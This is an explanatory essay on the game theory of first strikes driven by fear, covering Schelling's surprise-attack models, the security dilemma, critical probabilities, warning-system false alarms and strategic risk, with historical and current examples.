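# First-Strike Incentives When Rivals Distrust Each Other and Cannot Verify Readiness

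## What is a first strike driven by fear?

A first strike is an attack that one side makes before its rival has attacked. Some attackers want territory or plunder. Others would prefer peace, but attack because they think their rival is about to attack them and that whoever strikes second will fare much worse. Strategists began to seriously study attacks driven by fear in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear forces that might not survive a surprise attack. The same reasoning can draw any rivals into war if they don't know each other's plans.

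The standard illustration is a burglary described by the American economist Thomas Schelling in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and comes face to face with a burglar who also has a gun. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder means to shoot. Or he may think the householder expects him to shoot and so has a reason to fire, which gives the burglar a reason to fire sooner. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, even though neither man wants to kill the other.

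The same structure can arise without guns. Schelling saw it in two business partners who share the firm's money. Each is slightly tempted to run off with it, suspects the other is too, and knows the other suspects him. Schelling wrote the paper to find out whether two fully rational people could reason themselves into disaster this way, or whether it happens only to nervous people.

Three things make the hallway dangerous. The first is the first-strike advantage, which is how much better it is to shoot first than to be shot first. If both men wore armour that could stop the first bullet, neither would have much reason to hurry. The second is doubt about intentions. The householder can call out that he only wants the burglar gone, but he might say the same if he meant to shoot. Between states, this doubt extends to future intentions, because a government that is content with things as they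 are cannot bind its successors to stay content, as the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The third is doubt about readiness, meaning whether the rival could carry out a decisive act now. Each man can see that the other has a gun but not whether it is loaded.

### Gain, pre-emption and prevention

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes separated fear from greed as a motive for attack. He named three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes men invade for gain; "diffidence" (his word for distrust), which makes them invade for safety; and glory, which makes them fight for reputation. He thought the reasonable answer to distrust was "anticipation", which meant mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until no one left was strong enough to be a danger. Even people content to live within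 modest bounds have to do this, he added, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and would eventually overrun anyone who only stood on the defensive. Frightened and greedy people therefore behave alike in Hobbes's account, which is a large part of why intentions are so hard to infer from conduct.

"Anticipation" covers two motives that modern writers distinguish. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its rival is about to attack, and preventively when it wants to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. The political scientist Jack Levy writes in *Preventive War* that pre-emptors do not want war at all but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want war now because they expect to face a worse one later or to have to make ever larger concessions to avoid it.

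The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's air attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai, sent away the UN peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israeli aircraft then destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. How close Egypt was to attacking is still disputed. For prevention, one of Levy's examples is Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel feared that the reactor might one day help Iraq build a nuclear bomb. The reactor had not begun to operate, and nobody thought Iraq was about to attack.

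Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive, since most wars have several causes and he can think of none caused by that motive alone. A state with a preventive motive does not always strike first, because letting its rival make the first move shifts the blame. In his account, German leaders in 1914 wanted war before Russia grew stronger, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

One way to identify an attacker's motive is to ask what news would have made it call off the strike. Convincing proof that the rival is not about to attack would stop a pre-emptor. It would not stop a preventer, who would need proof that the rival will not grow stronger, or will never use its strength if it does. An attacker seeking gain would be encouraged to learn that the rival is peaceful and weak.

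### What readiness consists of

The word "ready" covers three different facts about a rival, and each is hard to observe for its own reason.

Capability is what the rival's forces could achieve if it used them. Outsiders can sometimes count weapons, but performance is harder to judge. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that the number of missiles the Soviet Union would need for a successful surprise attack depended on their explosive power and accuracy, and that Americans should not be confident about either. He thought closed societies had an advantage because they keep such secrets better. A government that misjudges its own weapons will not judge the enemy's any better, and Americans had made large errors about their own side. The columnist Joseph Alsop had overstated the number of American bomber bases in the NATO countries by a factor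 of more than ten, and the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

The state of alert is how soon the rival could act with what it has. It depends on fuel, crews and orders, and it can change within hours. Many people in 1958 believed that a third of America's strategic bombers were in the air and ready for combat at all times. Wohlstetter checked this against congressional hearings from 1956 and found that the bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about 4% of the time, and that this figure included planes with no bombs aboard. People were mistaken even though the United States was an open society and the hearings were on the public record. Some of what matters stays hidden in any society, such as how long a commander will wait to confirm a warning before he launches. A force that goes on alert out of fear can also look just like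 one that is about to attack.

Closeness to a breakthrough is how soon the rival will be able to do something decisive that it cannot do today. This may be the hardest of the three to judge, because the breakthrough does not exist yet and the people working on it have reason to hide their progress. Wohlstetter cites P. M. S. Blackett as a warning. Blackett was a Nobel prize-winning physicist who had worked on military operations during the Second World War, and he was as well qualified as any outsider to judge such progress. In a 1956 book, he decided it was fairly safe to ignore the possibility that the military was hiding a revolutionary invention. A few pages later, he considered a report that the Americans had found a way to make hydrogen bombs small enough for an intercontinental missile, and judged it unlikely. The report was correct, which invalidated his calculations about the nuclear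 balance.

Iran's nuclear programme is a current case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, had inspectors at Iranian facilities almost daily until the United States and Israel bombed several of them in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, that Iran has not let the agency into the bombed sites since. The agency can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of near-bomb-grade uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

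The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. President Trump has long insisted that the purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. By that account, the war is preventive. The 2025 bombing damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but it also ended the inspections that had shown outsiders how far the programme had advanced. The Business Times reported that Iran now argues it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack.

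Doubt about a rival's readiness can create two reasons to strike first. The rival may be ready, which is frightening and makes a case for pre-emption, or it may not be ready yet, which makes a case for prevention while there is an opening that could soon close. Suppose the burglar is fumbling with his gun, and the householder cannot tell whether he is about to fire or still loading it. The householder has some reason to shoot either way, and more information will not necessarily calm him, since he may only learn which reason he has.

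### How to read a payoff table

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic tool is a table like this one, in which two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to wait or attack without knowing the other's choice.

| Stag hunt | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A picks the row and B picks the column. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The payoffs are only rankings, from 4 for a side's best outcome to 1 for its worst. If A waits while B attacks (top right), A gets its worst outcome and B gets its second best.

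The ranking is the same as in the stag hunt, a story Jervis took from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if every man stays at his post. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay, and a hunter who voices his doubts gives the others a reason to leave. The table has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither side would gain by switching alone. In one both wait, and in the other both attack.

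Now swap each side's best and second-best outcomes, so that the thing it would like most is to attack a rival who is waiting.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each suspect does better by accusing the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet. A choice that is better whatever the other side does is called dominant. Attacking is dominant in this table, so the only equilibrium is for both sides to attack.

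The burglar and the householder are in a stag hunt, in which A attacks only if it doubts that B will wait. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, fear isn't needed to explain an attack, because A would attack even if it were certain that B would wait.

Rankings leave out how much better or worse each outcome is, and that can determine what a player chooses. Jervis imagined a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today. Even if he loves venison and trusts his friends, he will probably go after the rabbit, because he cannot survive being wrong about them even once. Jervis thought that distrust between states is driven most by how much a state would lose if it waited while the other side attacked.

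Officials sometimes draw up such a table without calling it one. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The memorandum covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and it recommended building. It omitted the peaceful outcome, in which neither built.

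### The security dilemma and the secure second strike

The householder was in trouble before he reached the hallway, because the gun he took for safety made the burglar dangerous to him. Jervis defined the security dilemma as the fact that many of the ways a state tries to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Private citizens can usually protect themselves without this problem, since bars on a window worry only criminals, but states often cannot. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. The security dilemma is mostly about acquiring arms, and it can go on for decades without fighting. It matters for first strikes because arms bought for protection may also be useful in a surprise attack, and the rival has to guess which use their owner intends.

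Some weapons reduce the pressure to strike first. A secure second-strike force would survive a first strike and could still retaliate, so a rival gains little by attacking early. According to Jervis, states that a surprise attack cannot destroy need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace, because they can wait for the other side to move and then respond.

Owning terrible weapons is not enough to deter an attack. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Wohlstetter wrote, and he listed what that takes. The force must be affordable to run in peacetime, without too many accidents and false alarms. It must then survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy its targets even if the enemy has sheltered or dispersed them. He applied this list to the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that ten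 hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, Wohlstetter put each one's chance of survival at around one in a million. An attacker who knew that would see the bombers more as an opportunity to attack than as a deterrent.

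## When does fear of attack make it rational to strike first?

Ranking the outcomes is enough to show that two frightened rivals might attack each other, but showing how frightened they have to be requires numerical values for the outcomes. Schelling's 1958 paper assigns these values in two models of the standoff between the householder and the burglar. In the first, both sides know how likely the other is to attack without good reason. In the second, each side depends on a warning system that makes mistakes. Each side's fear increases the other's only in the second model.

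### The critical probability

The two sides are Row and Column, named for their places in the table. Peace is worth 1 to each. A side that attacks while the other waits gets h, and its victim gets −h. If both attack at once, each is as likely to win as to lose, so the outcome is worth 0. Schelling took h to be less than 1, so even a successful surprise attack is worse than peace. His main example uses h = 0.5.

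| h = 0.5 | Column waits | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Row attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, and so far neither side has a reason to expect an attack. Schelling therefore gave each side a probability, P, of attacking when it should not. He did not specify what P represents. It could be the chance that the leaders are irrational, that they secretly prefer war, or that someone launches the force by mistake.

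Suppose Column has decided to wait but will attack anyway with probability P. If Row also waits, it gets peace with probability 1 − P and a surprise attack with probability P:

(1 − P) × 1 + P × (−h) = 1 − P − Ph

If Row attacks, it catches Column waiting with probability 1 − P and otherwise meets an attack already on its way:

(1 − P) × h + P × 0 = h − Ph

Waiting has the higher expected value when 1 − P − Ph > h − Ph. The Ph terms cancel, leaving P < 1 − h. The critical probability is therefore 1 − h, and striking first has the higher expected value when P is above it.

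When h is 0.5, Row should attack if it thinks Column is more likely than not to attack. If a surprise attack is nearly as good as peace, with h at 0.9, a 10% risk is enough. If even the winner is left with almost nothing, with h at 0.1, Row should wait unless the risk is above 90%. Row's own chance of attacking by mistake does not affect this choice, because a mistaken attack happens whatever Row had decided.

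### Why fears of fears add nothing

Row has to worry about more than Column's basic chance of attacking, because the householder's endless chain of suspicions applies here too. Schelling considered giving each suspicion its own probability and combining them all, but he gave this up because nothing in the situation determines the numbers. Each one has to be a separate guess, and a player can make only as many guesses as he has time and stamina for.

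Instead, he let both sides know the two P values and recomputed the table to check whether these values were enough to generate the other fears. Suppose P is 0.2 for each side. If both decide to wait, there is a 64% chance that neither attacks, a 16% chance that only Row does, a 16% chance that only Column does and a 4% chance that both do. The payoffs from the two surprise attacks cancel out, so Row's expected payoff is 0.64. If Row decides to attack while Column decides to wait, Row has an 80% chance of catching Column unprepared, which gives Row an expected payoff of 0.4.

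| P = 0.2 for each side | Column decides to wait | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row decides to wait** | 0.64, 0.64 | −0.4, 0.4 |
| **Row attacks** | 0.4, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

Both sides are worse off than before because there is now a 36% chance that somebody attacks. But waiting together is still the best outcome for both, so they still choose it. Fear does not add to the risk, which comes entirely from the two P values.

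Now raise P to 0.8 for each side.

| P = 0.8 for each side | Column decides to wait | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row decides to wait** | 0.04, 0.04 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| **Row attacks** | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

Attacking is now the dominant strategy, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and get 0, although each would have got 0.04 if both had waited.

One dangerous side is enough to cause this. If P is 0.8 for Column and 0.2 for Row, then Row, the calmer side, fears the more erratic Column and does better by attacking, whatever Column decides. Column would rather wait if Row waited (it would get 0.46, against 0.4 for attacking), but it can see that Row will attack, so it attacks too.

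In this game, fear therefore either leads Row to attack or has no effect, depending on whether Column's basic chance of attacking is above the critical probability. If it is, Row attacks without needing to consider what Column fears. If it is not, Row has no reason to attack out of fear. Column can work this out, so it does not need to fear a frightened Row. Row, in turn, does not need to fear that Column will attack out of such fear, so mutual suspicion does not build.

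Schelling got the same answer when he let the two sides move in turn, with a small chance of an irrational attack at every move. The incentive to strike first still comes entirely from this basic risk, which accumulates over a long standoff. At 10% a turn, a rival with seven turns left has a 52% chance of attacking, which is above the critical probability of 50% when h is 0.5. A player who looks ahead will therefore attack on his first turn.

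The result depends on two assumptions. One is that both sides know both P values, and each knows that the other knows them. Schelling assumed this to study the effects of fear when there was nothing to guess about. Real rivals have to make private judgements about each other, and those judgements can bring back the chain of suspicion.

The other assumption is that both sides will choose peace when it is the best outcome for both. The table does not guarantee this, since a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both attack. Schelling admitted that the assumption was weakest when peace is only slightly better than a surprise attack, because somebody might attack to be on the safe side, or for fear that the other would. He thought P could cover such attacks. But P would then partly measure the fear it was supposed to explain.

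### How a side can gain by weakening its own attack

Suppose P is 0.6 for Column and 0.2 for Row, with h still at 0.5. Column's 0.6 is above the critical probability, so Row attacks. Column expects the attack, and both get 0. If both had waited, Row would have got 0.12.

Now suppose Row cannot surprise Column, perhaps because its bombers are slow and Column would always see them coming. The most Row can get by attacking is then an even fight, worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.08 to Row, slightly less than before, because Row no longer gains anything when it attacks by mistake. But 0.08 is still better than 0, so Row waits. Column knows this, so it waits too and gets 0.56. Both sides are better off than they were when Row could win by surprise.

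Row's critical probability has risen from 1 − h, which is 50%, to 1/(1 + h), which is about 67%. Column's 60% probability of attacking lies between the two, so Row now waits where it would have attacked before. Row would have waited anyway below 50%, and it still attacks above 67%, even without hope of surprise, because if Column attacks, Row does better by attacking too than by waiting.

The argument extends to rivals who would rather win a war than have peace. If h is 1.5, each side's best outcome is to attack a rival who is waiting, and both attack. But if surprise attacks succeed only half the time, attacking a waiting rival is worth 0.75, and peace is the best outcome again. Schelling concluded that a government should be willing to reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, as long as the rival can see it do so, or even to pay to improve the rival's alert system. His two distrustful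 business partners might keep separate padlocks on the company safe. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

### Ellsberg's strike-or-wait calculation

Schelling assumes symmetrical payoffs, which are rare in practice. The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg worked out the critical probability for any set of payoffs and presented the idea in a public lecture in Boston in March 1959. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts*, he argued that American bases were so vulnerable that the Soviet Union might attack if it came to believe there was some probability of an American first strike. He was disputing what he said people had "almost universally assumed", that each side would regard starting a nuclear war as mutual suicide.

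Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared two mistakes that a government can make. It can attack a rival who would have waited, in which case it loses the difference between peace and the outcome of striking first. Or it can wait for a rival who attacks, in which case it loses the difference between a war in which both strike and one in which only the rival does. The critical probability, which he called the "critical risk", is:

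cost of attacking needlessly ÷ (cost of attacking needlessly + cost of waiting mistakenly)

With Schelling's payoffs, the two losses are 1 − h and h. They add up to 1, so the formula again gives 1 − h.

Ellsberg argued that a weapon can look useful by one measure and be dangerous by another. His example was a plan to station American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Some invented payoffs for the Soviet Union, with peace set at 0, show how his argument works.

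| American forces | Soviets strike, US waits | Both strike | US strikes, Soviets wait | Soviet critical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable bombers | −40 | −70 | −100 | 40 ÷ (40 + 30) = 57% |
| Vulnerable bombers, plus exposed missiles in Europe | −42 | −70 | −150 | 42 ÷ (42 + 80) = 34% |
| Missiles on submarines | −90 | −95 | −100 | 90 ÷ (90 + 5) = 95% |

The exposed missiles would do a great deal of damage if the United States fired first, but they do little to punish a Soviet first strike, because Soviet forces would destroy most of them on the ground. Soviet leaders therefore have slightly more to lose by attacking and much more to lose by waiting, so it takes less fear to make them attack. They also have more to fear, because they can see that the missiles make striking first more attractive to the United States. Submarines have the opposite effect. If striking first barely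 improves the outcome of a war, the Soviet Union should wait unless it is almost certain of an American attack.

Ellsberg thought the critical probability was an incomplete measure of safety, so he also looked at how much better waiting was than striking, which determines how large a shock the situation can absorb. With the vulnerable bombers in the table, if the Soviet Union sees a 30% chance of American attack, waiting is worth −30 to it and striking is worth −49. But if it is losing a limited war or facing uprisings among its allies, "peace" might be worth only −28 to it. The critical probability then falls to just under 29%, and a 30% chance of American attack is enough to make striking better than waiting. Worsening prospects can therefore make a government more dangerous even if neither side's forces have changed.

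Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, made the same point without numbers. A first strike can appeal to cautious people as a kind of insurance. It would be dreadful compared with peace, but leaders in a crisis may compare it with a worse war that they think the other side is about to start. Threatening an enemy with terrible damage does not deter him if he expects that damage whether or not he attacks. Schelling also objected to saying that accidents cause wars, because he thought accidents could only trigger decisions. He argued that a war starts when somebody decides it is too dangerous to wait.

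### Missed attacks and false alarms

In practice, a government has to judge from blips on a radar screen whether an attack has begun. It can do nothing because it mistakes an attacking plane for a seagull, or start a war over a seagull it mistakes for a plane. Better equipment may make both errors less common, but with existing equipment, requiring less evidence before responding means missing fewer attacks and responding to more false alarms.

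This was a pressing problem when Schelling was writing. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) describes how the US Air Force began putting up to a third of its strategic bombers on 15-minute alert in late 1957, so that a surprise attack would not catch them on the ground. Wohlstetter and his RAND colleagues had pointed out the year before that bombers which respond to ambiguous evidence will respond to false alarms. They proposed that the bombers turn back unless they received a further order to attack. When the head of the bomber force explained this to the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake the flights for an attack and launch their own. The same month, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko described how two fleets of bombers might meet over the Arctic, with each side taking the other's bombers as proof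 that war had begun.

The trade-off is easiest to see in a committee. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, considers an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. Suppose there are four members, and each of them votes to retaliate after 80% of real attacks and 10% of false ones. Aambø's formula then gives these results:

| Votes needed | Chance of retaliating after a real attack | Chance of retaliating after a false one |
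|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0.01% |

No rule is best on both counts. In Aambø's simulations of four-member alliances, requiring a majority usually gave the best balance, and letting one member decide for everyone did worst. But the simulations assume that members make their errors independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely. Because allies share intelligence, all four may be looking at the same faulty radar picture, in which case requiring three votes protects them much less than the table suggests.

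An analyst who waits for better evidence is less likely to raise a false alarm, but leaves the defenders less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats the decision to warn as this tradeoff and applies the analysis to the days before Pearl Harbor.

### How caution on one side becomes danger on the other

Schelling's model with warning systems keeps the payoffs of the earlier game and adds two probabilities. R is the chance that a side's warning system detects a real attack, and B is the chance that it gives a false alarm that leads the side to attack by mistake. Each side can adjust its system's sensitivity, but raising R also raises B. An attack on a waiting side is a surprise only if the victim's warning system fails, so it is worth (1 − R)h to the attacker, where R is the victim's chance of detection.

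P is still a side's total chance of attacking when it should not. It now consists of B and whatever fixed chance there is of an irrational attack. If Row's values are P and R and Column's are P′ and R′, the situation is worth this much to Row:

(1 − P)(1 − P′) + P(1 − P′)(1 − R′)h − P′(1 − P)(1 − R)h

The first term is the chance of peace. The second is what Row gains if it attacks by mistake and catches Column off guard, and the third is what Row loses if Column does the same to it. Row should raise R until catching more real attacks is no longer worth the extra false alarms. That point depends on P′. The more likely Column is to attack, the more willing Row should be to risk a false alarm.

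Suppose a crisis makes Row somewhat more afraid of Column. Row tells its radar crews to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Column may be sure that Row means no harm, but a mistaken attack would do as much damage as a deliberate one, so Column gives its own crews the same instruction. Row now faces a greater danger than the one it first responded to, so it tells its crews to act on even weaker evidence. Neither side ever decides to attack, and every step is a sensible response to a real increase in danger.

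In Wilson's illustrative example, h is 0.4 and false alarms are the only cause of attack. Each side's B is 0.4 when its system detects nothing and rises in a straight line to 0.7 when it detects everything. He chose these values arbitrarily to draw a graph, and they are far too high for any real warning system. If both sides start at 0.4, Row's best response is to raise its B to 0.51. Column responds by moving to 0.58, then Row moves to 0.62 and Column to 0.65. The adjustments get smaller until both sides settle at about 0.68. The chance that neither side attacks falls from 36% at the start to about 10% at the end.

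Schelling had failed to find this compounding in his earlier game, and he called it a multiplier, the economic term for how an extra dollar of investment can raise national income by more than a dollar. Wilson argues that the resemblance was no coincidence, since Schelling had spent the 1940s building models of national income and used the same mathematics here.

The size of the multiplier depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side responds to a rise in the other's B by raising its own by half as much. If a fault adds 3 percentage points to Row's B, Column adds 1.5, Row adds another 0.75, and so on, until Row's B is 4 points higher and Column's is 2 points higher. In general, if Row's rate of response is s and Column's is s′, the original shock is multiplied by 1/(1 − ss′), which here is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33. If each side responds at a rate of 0.9, the multiplier is more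 than 5. If the product of the two rates reaches 1, the increases don't level off, and Schelling called the system explosive.

Schelling called a position stable if the two sides' adjustments die away, so a stable position can still be likely to end in war. The two sides in Wilson's example are in such a position with only a 10% chance of avoiding war. Strategists soon began using "stability" to mean that both sides had a secure second strike. Wilson finds no sign that Schelling had this meaning in mind when he wrote the paper, and thinks strategists borrowed the word to describe policies they had already been recommending for years.

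The result doesn't depend on the assumption that each player treats the other's current setting as fixed. A critic could object that players who have just watched that setting move should learn to expect further changes, and William Fellner had made the same complaint about a well-known model of competing firms. But Schelling also considered two sides that know each other's equipment, cannot see each other's settings and must choose once. A pair of settings is an equilibrium of that game if each is the best response to the other, and the step-by-step adjustments stop at the same point. Players who can foresee the whole process still have no reason to choose anything else.

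When Column makes its system more sensitive, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake but also harder to surprise. Row then gains less from a mistaken attack of its own, which gives it a reason to be more careful about false alarms. Schelling showed that this effect can outweigh the increased danger from Column, in which case Row's best response is to make its own system less sensitive. In this model, each side's alarm therefore tends to increase the other's, but whether it does depends on the equipment.

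Fear compounds more simply between people who do not calculate. If the householder and the burglar make each other more nervous, and nervousness makes each more likely to fire, the chance that either fires can keep rising even without a warning system. Schelling noticed that a committee of rational members could behave the same way. If members differ in how much danger they will accept, and luck partly determines who turns up to vote, the chance of a majority for attack rises gradually as the danger grows.

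Schelling later proposed that a government could frighten its rival by deliberately raising the risk that a confrontation would lead to accidental war. In 1961 he advised President Kennedy that if nuclear weapons were used in the crisis over Berlin, the purpose should be to impress Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that this approach fits badly with his work on preventing wars that nobody wants. It quotes Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, who thought that somebody would eventually see through the bargaining and take the advantages of striking first.

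### Why it is hard to agree on being less alert

Both sides in the warning-system model would be better off if both were less sensitive. If they are identical, the situation is worth (1 − P)² to each, so they would do best with no false alarms, even if that meant having no warning systems. This holds only while h, the value of winning by surprise, is below 1, the value of peace. If h is above 1, each side would be tempted to attack a rival that had no warning system, so both need some warning to remove the temptation. With h at 1.5, each side has to be able to detect at least a third of attacks.

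Neither side can check whether the other has kept such an agreement. An inspector might be able to confirm that a country has no radar stations, but he could not see how sensitive an existing system is. That depends largely on how long a commander will wait to be sure of an attack, which the commander may not know himself. A breach would be discovered only when it led to an attack, and by then it would be too late to object. Each side also has a reason to cheat, since a sensitive system makes it safer whatever the other does, so the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma.

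Schelling saw a related difficulty at the end of a crisis. Suppose both sides have gone on full alert and now realise there was no cause for alarm. Neither wants to stand down first, because the other would then be in an excellent position to attack. But while both remain on alert, false alarms are more likely to occur and more likely to be taken seriously. He thought governments should plan in advance how to stand down together, and that they might accept inspection during an emergency that they would never allow at other times.

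If the settings cannot be controlled, the two sides can try to improve the equipment, so that each level of detection comes with fewer false alarms. Schelling warned, however, that some improvements would lead to more false alarms. Suppose a country detects 40% of attacks, with a 3.2% chance of a false alarm. New radar then halves the false alarms at every level of detection. The country could keep detecting 40% of attacks and cut its chance of a false alarm to 1.6%. But raising the detection rate now adds fewer false alarms than before, which gives the country a reason to detect more. If false alarms rise with the square of the detection rate, and the harm from a false alarm and the value of catching an attack are unchanged, the country's best choice is now to detect 80% of attacks and accept a 6.4% chance of a false alarm, which doubles the risk of attacking its rival by mistake.

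More information can also weaken deterrence when it is unclear who is responsible for an attack. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study a defender who can miss an attack, see one that did not happen or blame the wrong attacker. They find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but that detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or insisting on too much certainty about who was responsible, can be harmful. They also find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, but that it should not always commit to retaliating more after every kind of signal.

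The more reliable improvement is to depend less on warning. In his 1960 article, Schelling treated fast warning and well-protected forces as two ways of ensuring that a country could retaliate. They compete for money and lead to very different decisions when an alarm goes off. A country that has to launch within 15 minutes risks starting a war by mistake if it launches and losing its forces if it doesn't. A country with a secure second strike can wait to find out whether the alarm is real, and its rival, knowing this, can wait too. Schelling's example was keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. He was willing to suppose that critics were right that this would cause more accidents. But airborne bombers are safe from a surprise attack on their bases, so an accident would be less likely to lead to war.

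### When other parties may be watching

These calculations all assume only two sides. Schelling briefly considered what happens when there are more, using the example of two armed watchmen patrolling the same building at night. Each might meet the other in the dark and mistake him for a burglar. They would be safer if both agreed to be slower to shoot, but the possibility of a real burglar limits how slow they can safely be. Similarly, two countries gain less from relaxing their alert systems if a third might attack either of them.

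Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considers any agent that has found another nearby and must decide whether to strike it, cooperate with it or leave it alone, without knowing who else is there. The paper's best-known application is to civilisations that detect each other across space. An unseen third party might punish whoever strikes first, or help an agent that holds back. In one example, an agent knows that its neighbour will attack it in every later period. If nobody else is involved, striking first is clearly better. Over three periods, the agent can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

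Striking remains the better choice however the agent expects third parties to behave only if it thinks there is at most a 44.5% chance that one of them will act. Above that level, some beliefs about what they would do make it better not to strike. The limit falls as the agent looks further ahead, because a third party has more time to help or do harm. Dam calculates a limit of 39.8% with six later periods and 3.9% with 200. An agent that cares about the distant future therefore needs to be almost sure that nobody else will act before it can justify a first strike by considering only its neighbour, even when it knows that the neighbour will attack.

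## Why can two sides that both prefer peace still attack?

In Schelling's first model, mutual suspicion adds nothing to the danger because neither side has to guess about the other. But if two governments that both value peace highly each estimate its worth with a small private error, that error can be enough to make them attack, even though they could have kept the peace if both had known the exact value.

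### The price of a private judgement

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel proved this with a game in which two sides repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, they get the benefits of peace for that period and then choose again. If either attacks, peace ends for good. If only one side attacks, it gets F and its victim gets S, while if both attack, each gets W. F is the highest of these three payoffs and S is the lowest.

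Let V be the long-run value of peace, which is the sum of the benefits of unbroken peace with later periods given less weight. When V is common knowledge, peace is possible as long as V is at least F. The size of S doesn't matter, however terrible it is to be the victim, because two sides that have settled on peace have no reason to expect a surprise attack.

Now let each side form its own estimate of the value of peace, with a small error that the other cannot see. Each side now faces strategic risk, since it cannot be sure what the other will decide. If the two are equally strong, peace is possible only when

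V > F + W − S

The extra amount, W − S, is how much better it is to attack than to wait when the rival is attacking. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this the preemptive incentive, and they call F − V, the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, the predatory incentive. Only the predatory incentive can rule out peace under common knowledge, but under strategic risk the preemptive incentive matters too. It keeps its full weight even when the errors are so small that the two sides almost never misread each other.

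In Schelling's game, if his value of 1 for peace stands for V, then F is h, W is 0 and S is −h, so F + W − S is 2h. With common knowledge, peace is possible for any h up to 1, but once strategic risk is taken into account, it is possible only when h is below 0.5. The critical probability in his game, 1 − h, must then be above one half.

| Applying the formula to Schelling's payoffs (V = 1) | h = 0.4 | h = 0.6 |
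|---|---|---|
| Critical probability | 60% | 40% |
| V needed with common knowledge | at least 0.4 | at least 0.6 |
| V needed under strategic risk | more than 0.8 | more than 1.2 |
| Is peace possible under strategic risk? | Yes | No |

### Why tiny errors matter

Suppose h = 0.6 and each side's estimate of V can be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. If both sides estimate V at 1, each can be certain that peace is much better than a surprise attack and that the other side thinks so too.

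They attack anyway because of what governments with much lower estimates would do. A government that thought peace was worth less than 0.6 would attack even if it was sure its rival would wait. A government with an estimate of 0.61 gains only 0.01 by waiting if its rival also waits. But there is a 12.5% chance that the rival's estimate is below 0.6, in which case the rival will attack, and being caught waiting would leave this government 0.6 worse off. So it attacks as well. This moves the line below which governments attack above 0.6, and the line then moves up again because a government just above it has the same worry about a rival just below it.

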